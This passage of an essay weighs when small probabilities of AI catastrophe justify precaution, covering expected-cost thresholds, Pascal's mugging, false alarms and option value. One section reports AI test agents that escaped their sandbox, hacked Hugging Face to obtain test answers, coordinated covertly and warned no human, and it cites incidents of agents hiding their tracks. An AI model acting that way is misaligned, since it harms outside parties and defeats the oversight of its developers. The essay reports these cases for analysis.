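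Jones assumes that the baseline risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The calculation values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Counting a future population the size of today's raises the original 15.8% to 29.5%.

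Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the most uncertain inputs at random from ranges he chose.

| Assumptions | Average best spending (share of GDP a year) | Simulations favouring at least 1% | Simulations favouring nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, future people ignored | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Risk of 0–2%, some weight on future people | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk of 0–10%, future people ignored | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

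The simulations in which it is best to spend nothing combine a low risk with ineffective measures. Starting from the baseline, Jones finds that spending stops being worthwhile if it is five times less effective, if it can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if the risk is 0.1%. The percentages in the table also depend on his ranges, so the fact that spending at least 1% is best in two thirds of the simulations does not mean there is a two-thirds chance that such spending is justified.

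In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) repeats the 8% average and quotes Jones as saying that even a 1% probability justifies economically large measures. But the inputs in the March 2025 version of the paper don't seem to support that claim. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes two thirds of the removable risk, yet in the paper, removing all of that risk is worth only 60% of one year's GDP.

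The likely cause is that the model treats the decade as one period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes a life count for ten times too much against a decade of spending. Measuring both in years raises the risk at which the first dollar becomes worth spending from about 0.24% to 2.4%. The best level of spending at a 1% risk is then zero. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%.

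Large spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or the measure more effective. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and either figure is high enough. His assumption about effectiveness is also fairly pessimistic, since it implies that spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade would remove only about 3% of the total risk. If it removed a tenth of the risk, a 1% risk would be enough. Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, an AI company, though Platypus Economics notes that he wrote the paper before the move.

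Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask instead whether society should develop transformative AI at all. They assume that it would raise economic growth to 30% a year. In their baseline, development is worthwhile only if the immediate, one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. They find that at a risk of about 1%, it would be worth paying at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger entirely. This doesn't justify paying the same for a measure that might barely work.

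Their 0.28% depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer. Platypus Economics describes a bet with 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction every year for 40 years, or a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. If a given percentage rise in income adds as much to well-being for the rich as for the poor, the bet is worth taking.

### Dangerous before it is useful

The Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch argues that AI's mistakes in ordinary office work don't show that catastrophe is a distant concern. Nageswaran summarises his argument in *Do humans know when to stop?* An AI system that replaces a worker has to be right almost every time across a wide range of tasks, but one that breaks into computers could be dangerous even if it succeeded only half the time.

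The difference arises because an attacker who fails can try again, while a worker's mistakes stay in the work. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, give an attacker a 97% chance of at least one break-in. An AI system that gets each task right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 tasks without an error.

The argument is weaker for attacks that need a long series of steps and allow no second attempt. If each step has a 50% chance of success, a ten-step attack succeeds about once in a thousand tries. Failed attempts may also alert the defenders. Burn-Murdoch's point therefore applies more directly to break-ins than to human extinction, but it still means that slow adoption by employers is poor evidence of safety.

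### The attack on Hugging Face

Two weeks after Burn-Murdoch's column, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in. The attackers turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. Such agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. Transformer's *AI’s warning shot has arrived* describes how it happened. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment without internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke in and took them.

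OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to see what they could do. But nobody had asked them to leave the test environment or attack a real company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned website that draws on METR's work, has data on 1,206 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. According to the site, METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn a human.

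The attack disproves the claim that models will stay within their instructions unless a person tells them to do harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments and trying to cover their tracks.

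It is much less clear how often agents do this. A count of 44 incidents gives no rate without the number of tasks that agents carried out. The 700 participants don't give a rate either, because all 1,206 agents in the data were involved in the incident in some way, and OpenAI had tested thousands. The number is still worrying because hundreds of agents can fail together, and a company that relied on its agents to report one another would have received no reports.

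The evidence about a larger catastrophe is even weaker. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, the damage was small, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, lists further mitigating factors: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, and OpenAI may have set up the test environment badly. The post still calls the attack a textbook case of misalignment, because people who worry about AI have always expected it to pursue an assigned goal by means that nobody wanted.

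That expectation limits how much the attack should change their minds. Suppose that before July someone put the chance of a later AI catastrophe at 5%. If they thought such an attack was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, they should now put the chance of catastrophe at 9.5%. If they thought an attack was 95% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 90% likely otherwise, they should put it at 5.3%. The attack should most change the minds of people who thought it could happen only if AI was very dangerous.

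### Buying time

The attack was one of two reasons the head of Anthropic gave for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors.

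Amodei proposes measures short of a halt. He wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whether or not its competitors did.

He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He believes that researchers now can, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so a slowdown would prevent more of the loss than it would have then. He gives no figure for the reduction, but it wouldn't have to be large. If a slowdown cost 5% of one year's GDP, or $4,250 per American, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about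 0.04 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the people who might die waiting for treatments that faster progress would have brought.

*‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, supports a slowdown by comparing three possible futures. The fears may turn out to be exaggerated. A disaster that humanity survives may force governments to act, as the thalidomide disaster led Britain to regulate drugs in the 1960s. Or the disaster may be so large that being proved right helps no one.

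Societies often set their thresholds by trial and error, tightening the rules after an accident and relaxing them when nothing happens. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody could tighten the rules afterwards and a quiet period is only weak reassurance. If the risk were 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of getting through ten years unharmed. This is a good reason not to wait for proof. Even optimists about AI have some reason to want safeguards, since Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that a disaster could provoke a public backlash and excessive regulation.

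A measure may be easy to adopt because it does very little. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the risk depends on how people build AI and that the right choices could make it very small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes the essay's most specific promise, which is that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. If there were six more generations of models between today's systems and the most dangerous ones, as he assumes, the waiting periods would total 84 days, far short of a year or two.

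Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and asked Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the postponement, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He believes an international agreement is probably necessary, because the United States isn't that far ahead of China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Both think the danger justifies action, but they disagree about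 how long the safety research will take, and so about whether a short delay would achieve much.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can justify acting on a small probability, an even larger loss seems to justify acting on an even smaller one, without limit. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far larger reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promise until it outweighs whatever small probability Pascal gives it. In the same way, the threshold *C*/*L* approaches zero as *L* grows, so someone who follows the formula will act on the word of anyone who describes a terrible enough disaster.

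This problem is most serious for arguments about AI that count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, lowering its probability by one in a billion saves a thousand lives in expectation. Someone could claim that reduction for almost any project, and no experiment could show that the claim was false.

One reply is that many stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe are much higher than that. The medians of 5% and 10% in the survey that Jones cites are closer to the chance of rolling a particular number on a die than to the chance that the mugger keeps his promise. Growiec and Prettner use about 1% to represent the low estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and place it at the bottom of the range among experts.

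Another reply is to leave future generations out. If only living people count and each life is valued at $10 million, the possible loss is limited. A measure that cost $1,000 per person and removed a tenth of the risk would then be worth taking if the risk were above 0.1%. Someone could still dispute that threshold, but they couldn't lower it by assuming larger future populations.

A small probability does not by itself make an argument suspicious. According to Platypus Economics, airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is roughly $18 a person for a 1-in-70,000 chance of being saved, and few people would call it a swindle. However, nobody can count averted extinctions the way researchers can count the lives airbags save.

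These replies answer the objection for a government considering a measure with a real chance of working, but not for a project that is very unlikely to make a difference. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it, the relevant probability is one in ten billion.

### When every choice is dangerous

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids everything, because both regulating and not regulating create risks. Building advanced AI could end in a loss of control, while stopping could allow an authoritarian state to build it first and would postpone medical treatments. Someone who had to prove an option harmless before choosing it could neither build nor stop.

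Restricting the principle to catastrophic and irreversible harm excludes many smaller risks, but not the possibility that a dictatorship uses AI to make its power permanent. Anyone who fears both this and another irreversible catastrophe has to ask which is more probable, which is worse and how much each measure would affect them. The weak principle allows these questions, and the expected-cost rule is one way to answer them.

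The contradiction also arises less often than the objection implies. It is a serious problem for a unilateral halt lasting many years, but admitting evaluators to AI companies or investigating incidents like the one at Hugging Face creates no comparable danger, so even a strict version of the principle could consistently support those measures. Lifland's plan also reduces the conflict, because a country that resumes development if negotiations fail limits how far it can fall behind.

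### Made-up probabilities

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. A critic can reasonably say that 1%, 5% and 10% are all invented, and that putting them into an equation only hides this. When Jones raises the top of his range of probabilities from 2% to 10%, the share of his simulations that favour spending nothing falls from a third to an eighth, and he had no observations to help him choose between the ranges.

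As with the costs, a decision implies a view of the probability even if no one states a number. If the safety programme described earlier would remove a tenth of the risk, someone who rejects it on cost grounds is treating the chance of extinction as less than 0.85%. They may be right, but that figure needs as much support as a researcher's 5%. If it would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 8.5%, and the programme would be worth its cost at an estimate of 10% but not at 5%. A rough guess is therefore a poor basis for deciding on an expensive measure that might not work, though it is good enough for an effective, inexpensive one.

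Other critics distrust the people who supply the numbers. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. The Irish Times column lists possible motives for the industry's calls to slow down, including escaping an expensive race, forming a cartel or heading off outside regulation. These are good reasons to discount what an AI company's chief executive says about the danger, although a company that sells AI also has an interest in playing it down. They are weaker reasons to discount the survey, whose respondents qualified by publishing in leading AI venues, whether or not they worked for a company.

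## The view that false alarms are costly too

The case for acting on a small chance of catastrophe is strongest when the precaution is cheap. A safety programme costing 1% of GDP a year for ten years would be worthwhile at a 0.85% risk of extinction if it removed a tenth of that risk, but this calculation includes only the money spent. People who want stronger evidence before governments act argue that precautions against AI can also delay useful products, stay in place after the danger has passed, give more power to whoever controls the technology, and draw money and talented people away from other problems. A warning that proves false may also make people less willing to listen to the next one.

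Some of these costs add to *C*, the cost of the precaution. If they tripled the cost of the programme from $8,500 to $25,500 per person, the threshold would rise from 0.85% to 2.55%, which is still below many experts' estimates of the risk.

A precaution that could cause a disaster of its own is a bigger problem. Suppose a measure removes a fraction *e* of the chance of catastrophe but adds a chance *k* of something equally bad, such as a permanent dictatorship. Its expected benefit, *peL*, must then exceed *C* + *kL*, so the threshold becomes

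*C*/(*eL*) + *k*/*e*

If *k* is one in a thousand and *e* is a tenth, the second term is 1%, and the programme's threshold rises from 0.85% to 1.85%. If *k* is one in a hundred, the threshold is above 10%. A larger *L* shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the severity of extinction can't by itself justify a measure with serious dangers of its own.

### Costs that are easy to miss

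Under the innovation principle, regulators should count lost benefits, which are easy to overlook because nobody knows who would have received them. Patients can complain about harm from a faulty AI diagnosis, but they never learn that a blocked system would have found their tumour. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments also make costly rules because of omission bias (judging harm from acting more harshly than harm from failing to act) and because small, well-organised groups can win protection at everyone else's expense.

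Counting the lost benefits can change a decision. The regulator in the first section thought releasing an unsafe model was a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, so its threshold for delaying was about 1%. If the model would help doctors so much that a needless delay was five times as bad as the regulator had assumed, the threshold would rise to 5/105, or 4.8%. A regulator who saw a 2% chance that the model was unsafe should then release it instead of delaying it.

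Badly designed rules can lose these benefits without making anyone safer. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of labelling all AI used in insurance or hiring as high-risk, which would cover both software that decides who gets a job and software that only converts scanned forms into text. But the essay also argues that regulation and innovation are not opposites. After the US Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

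Governments may also keep a restriction after the reason for it has gone. While a ban is in force, few people can use the product, so little new evidence of its safety emerges. Bostrom, whose work on the timing of AI appears below, worries that a brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. Officials could find the same reasons to extend it each time it was due to end.

The US has reversed some security measures and kept others. The government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. But when the FBI expanded its surveillance after terrorist attacks with dynamite, Americans accepted a lasting increase in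 government power.

Restrictions on who may build AI could concentrate power in companies as well as governments. They could also leave thousands of applications dependent on one model, so that a single flaw would expose them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Only employees of a few companies would have the access needed to study the safety of the most capable models. A national security exemption could move AI development into the military, where the public would know less about it.

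Focusing on AI can divert resources from measures that would work against several dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics have long accused governments of spending too little on pandemic prevention. Restricting access to dangerous biological materials helps against terrorists whether or not they use AI, while restricting an AI model can help only against those who need it.

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need one and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model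 without an industry-wide agreement. But a company that waits alone loses customers to its competitors, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so it may not wait as long as is best for everyone.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case against basing policy on forecasts of an AI catastrophe. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, like earlier general-purpose technologies, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before they benefit from a new capability. They do worry about terrorism, cyberwarfare, threats to democracy and companies using AI in ways that increase inequality, which they consider the most common of these harms.

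They object to probability estimates because there is nothing to base them on. A car insurer has records of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no such records or rules, so their estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are just as uncertain, and a restriction meant to reduce the risk may increase it.

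They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of breaking this principle. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed a California AI safety bill did so because they thought it exceeded the government's legitimate authority. However, a government that allows a dangerous technology also relies on a controversial belief, and exposes people who reject that belief to the danger. The argument is stronger against a ban on building models than against a requirement to report accidents, because the requirement limits freedom much less.

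Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help whichever forecast is right, rather than relying on probabilities. They call this approach resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reports of accidents, more technical experts in government, and better defences for the computers in hospitals and power grids.

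The threshold formula shows why little evidence is needed to justify such measures. If a measure has everyday benefits worth *D* whether or not the claim about AI is true, its net cost is *C* − *D*, and the threshold falls to (*C* − *D*)/(*eL*). Suppose a hospital can spend $1 million on computer security that would prevent half of a $10 million loss from an AI-run attack. The threshold is 20%. If the same security also saves $800,000 by stopping ordinary criminals, the threshold is 4%. If it saves $1 million, the hospital should buy it even if the claim about AI is certainly false.

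But not all of their proposals help in every case. They also favour releasing some models for anyone to download, because this increases competition and gives defenders better tools. They admit that open release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would only affect future releases, because a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

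In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. They argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it is meant to prevent harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

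They also doubt that such restrictions would achieve much. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are public and rivals can match the best models within months. A restriction that buys only a few months may prevent only a small share of the expected loss, which raises the threshold for adopting it. Defenders could still use those months to fix their systems, so the essay raises little objection to voluntary tests before release.

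Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience has its own practical problem. It needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government has a poor record of providing them. A fair comparison of restrictions and resilience would be based on how governments are likely to carry out each.

The larger disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance and how bad the worst case is. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in its capabilities. If that is right, there may not be enough time to strengthen all the hospitals and power grids. Stronger defences might still prevent some catastrophes, but resilience also includes recovery, which is impossible after extinction.

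### Lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares developing advanced AI to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is misleading because about 170,000 people already die every day, and a superintelligent AI could, in his view, cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares building it immediately with never building it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Building it therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97%.

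The 97% cutoff depends on a very large gain in lifespan and on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. If the gain stayed the same but people discounted future years by 3% a year, it would be 44%.

Few people propose never building it, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make it safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before AI, *m*₁ the rate afterwards, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In his basic model, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to

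(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. People should then wait a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, about eight months if it starts at 20%, and not at all if it starts at 5%.

These delays are probably too short. Bostrom turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The actual rate is only about 0.8% of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year), because most people are not close to the end of their lives. At that rate, waiting at least a little longer is worthwhile at any risk above about 6%, not 19%.

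The deaths that AI could have prevented during a delay still matter. The previous section estimated that a slowdown costing 5% of one year's GDP would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.04 percentage points. If the slowdown also delayed by a year an AI that would have prevented practically every death that year, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 points. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, which is more plausible given how long medical trials take, the figure would be about 0.12 points.

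Bostrom suggests developing AI quickly and then, in many of the cases he considers, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from testing the actual system. An earlier pause could use up the public's patience before a pause was most needed. It could also let computing hardware improve while AI development stood still, making progress more sudden when development resumed.

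His model considers only people already alive, and he says it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In a forum post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Including future generations would make extinction far worse and justify longer delays, but it would also bring back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

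### When the villagers stop running

Unlike the other harms of a false alarm, lost credibility affects later warnings. The shepherd's 10% threshold, based on a $60 cost of running and a $600 loss, assumes that the villagers always come. Roulston and Smith instead assume that people respond to fewer warnings when more of them are false.

Let *w* be the probability at which the shepherd shouts and *q* the share of his warnings that the villagers act on. A higher *w* means fewer false alarms, so the model sets

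*q* = *w*^*λ*

where *λ* measures how intolerant the villagers are of false alarms. When *λ* is zero, they respond to every warning.

Suppose the shepherd's probabilities are reliable and every value from 0% to 100% is equally common. Writing *c* for *C*/*L*, the average cost per occasion is

*L* × [1/2 − *q*(1 − *w*²)/2 + *qc*(1 − *w*)]

The first term is the loss if nobody ever responds, the second is the loss that responding prevents, and the third is the cost of running. When *λ* is 1, the threshold that makes the total smallest is

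*w* = [2*c* + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)] / 3

For the villagers, *c* is 0.1 and the best threshold is 59%, almost six times *C*/*L*.

| Intolerance (*λ*) | Response if he shouts at 10% | Average cost if he shouts at 10% | Best threshold | Average cost at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $57 | 10% | $57 |
| 0.2 | 63% | $147 | 33% | $118 |
| 1 | 10% | $276 | 59% | $199 |

Never shouting would cost $300. With the most intolerant villagers in the table, shouting at a probability of 10% saves only $24 of that. Waiting until the probability is 59% saves another $77 because the villagers come more often. But the average cost is still more than three times what it would be if they always came, so a better threshold recovers only part of what the village loses through impatience.

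Roulston and Smith suggest that this could justify the UK Met Office's practice, at the time, of issuing early warnings of severe weather only when the probability reached 60%. They also find that a higher threshold helps less when confident forecasts are rare. If people respond only to near-certain warnings and forecasters can hardly ever give one, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%.

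That limits what the model implies for AI. The model gives a good reason not to issue frequent public warnings about job losses or new AI models on weak evidence, but a weaker reason to delay a warning about an extinction risk, since conclusive evidence may not arrive in time. The higher threshold applies only to warnings that other people have to act on. A company that can fix its own security flaw doesn't need to convince anyone else, so it should keep using *C*/*L* as its threshold.

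### Whether people do stop listening

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the idea by asking people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer aid that sometimes gave false alarms. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives detailed results for an experiment with this design. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the right threshold for salting was a 20% chance of a freeze. The analysis covered 354 students, who each made 60 decisions.

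LeClerc varied the probability of freezing at which the aid recommended salt. Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing. The compliance score compares their decisions with those of students who received no advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

| Aid's threshold | Warnings that were false | Freezes without a warning (out of 18) | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
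|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The students did react to false alarms. Those with the 10% threshold trusted the forecasts least and made the worst decisions. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. At 40%, compliance fell, perhaps because the aid had missed more than half of the freezes and lost credibility as a result.

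Showing the probability worked better. With the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and reduced the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991. Someone who always followed the advice would have had an expected cost of $920. This supports Roulston and Smith's recommendation that forecasters publish probabilities and let users choose their thresholds.

The experiment can't show how people respond to a reliable source, because more than half of the warnings were false in every group. Students playing for a few dollars may also behave differently from families deciding whether to shelter from a tornado.

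Evidence from real tornadoes points to a larger effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false. After controlling for other differences between the tornadoes, they found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. They measured casualties, not whether people took shelter, so something else about those areas could explain part of the result.

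*Cry Wolf Effect?* gives a different picture, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About 75% of tornado warnings in the country are false alarms, but respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and the actual share of false alarms in their county didn't predict whether they took protective action. Their answers may not match what they do in an emergency. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can reduce compliance, but probably by much less than the most intolerant case in the table assumes.

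Unlike a tornado warning, which expires within hours, a warning that AI may cause a catastrophe often has no date, so people can decide it was false while the danger is still growing. Bostrom expects that people who call for a pause will lose credibility if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows. But someone who says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe is also saying there is a 90% chance that none will happen. Others can judge a warning more fairly if it states a probability and a time period.

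### Alleged false alarms in regulation

Supporters of precaution reply that regulators rarely act on false alarms. Hansen and Tickner examine this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. They searched the literature for regulations that people had called false alarms and interviewed experts, finding 88 cases. They accepted only four as real false alarms: the US response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions or other measures prompted by fears about saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight.

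In the other cases, they concluded that the risk was real, that scientists had not settled the question, that the government had never regulated it, or that the regulation had replaced one risk with another. Many of the examples that critics of precaution cite therefore don't support their argument.

The 88 precautionary regulations were alleged mistakes, not a random sample, so finding 4 mistakes among them doesn't show how often such regulations are mistaken. Nobody knows how many false alarms went unnoticed. Some of the unsettled cases could also be false alarms, especially if a ban stopped people from collecting the evidence that would have settled them. BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* therefore goes too far in describing the report as evidence that early alarms are rarely false.

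The report's publisher, the European Environment Agency, also has a position in the debate. Another chapter, *More or less precaution?*, attributes opposition to the precautionary principle to vested interests and to scientists who demand too much evidence. The classification may still be right, but deciding whether a risk was real often involves judgement, and researchers with different views might classify some cases differently.

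Regulators of chemicals and medicines can often test a substance on cells or animals and look for illness in people who have already used it. Forecasts that future AI models will escape human control rest on much less direct evidence, so more of them could be wrong. False alarms about AI could also do more harm. A manufacturer that loses one chemical can often use another, but there may be no substitute for a general-purpose technology. Hansen and Tickner's record is therefore more relevant to a rule prompted by an actual incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, than to a long halt based on what models might do in the future.

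## The view that one should test first and keep choices reversible

Many economists would say that a government has more options than acting on a claim about AI or ignoring it, the two choices that most arguments for and against precaution consider. A regulator who can't tell whether a model is dangerous can test it, let a few hundred people use it, or wait six months and look again. An action that the regulator can later undo also needs much less evidence than a permanent one. How good this advice is depends on how much a test costs, how soon it produces results, and how much harm the delay does.

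### What an answer is worth

Suppose someone gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and a false alarm and a miss would each cause a loss of 100. The threshold for acting is 50%, so they should ignore the claim, with an expected loss of 30. Learning the truth first would prevent both errors, so perfect knowledge is worth 30 to them. If each error caused a loss of only 1, the threshold would still be 50%, but the same knowledge would be worth 0.3.

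Perfect knowledge is worth the smaller of *pb* and (1 − *p*)*a*, which is the expected loss from the better choice available without it. For given *a* and *b*, it is worth most when the probability is exactly at the threshold, and almost nothing to someone who is already nearly certain.

A cheap hedge can reduce the value of learning the truth. If the translator in the first section could only resign or stay, staying would have an expected cost of $24,000 at a probability of 30%, so it would be worth paying up to $24,000 to learn the truth. With the evening course available, the only possible error is wasting $6,000 on it. The chance of that is 70%, so learning the truth is worth only $4,200.

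Real tests are imperfect. In the example where either error costs 100, a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, reduces the expected cost from 30 to 20, so it is worth 10. A test that is right 70% of the time or less is worth nothing, because even after a positive result the claim would be no more likely than not, so the result could not improve the decision.

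Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, propose a way to measure what another study is worth without requiring anyone to state a probability. Their "A-value" is the highest cost at which running a follow-up study is still better than deciding now. The measure relies on minimax regret, the rule of minimizing the largest possible expected shortfall from the best decision.

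They applied it to 42 evaluations of programmes that give poor people cash, assuming each programme would cost $10 million to roll out. The median A-value was about $3,500, but a few programmes for which more research was worth a great deal raised the mean to about $310,000. Only three of the programmes would justify a $500,000 follow-up study.

Their calculation leaves out any benefits people lose while waiting for the second study. That is reasonable when the delay is short and the policy will last for decades, but many claims about AI concern harm that could grow during the delay.

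### Keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as developing a wild area. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates such a decision with a forest that a country could clear for farming. The country knows the value of the crops but not of the forest's unstudied species. Keeping the forest now and clearing it later is worth 140 whether or not the species prove valuable. Keeping it permanently is worth 320 if they do and 60 if they don't.

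Suppose the species in the forest are equally likely to prove valuable or not, and clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. Preserving it for ever is worth 190 on average, so clearing it is better if those are the only two options. But a country that waits can keep the forest if the species prove valuable and clear it if they don't, which is worth 230 on average. Immediate clearing would have to be worth more than 230 to be the best choice.

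The difference between 230 and 190 is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in a form equivalent to

option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

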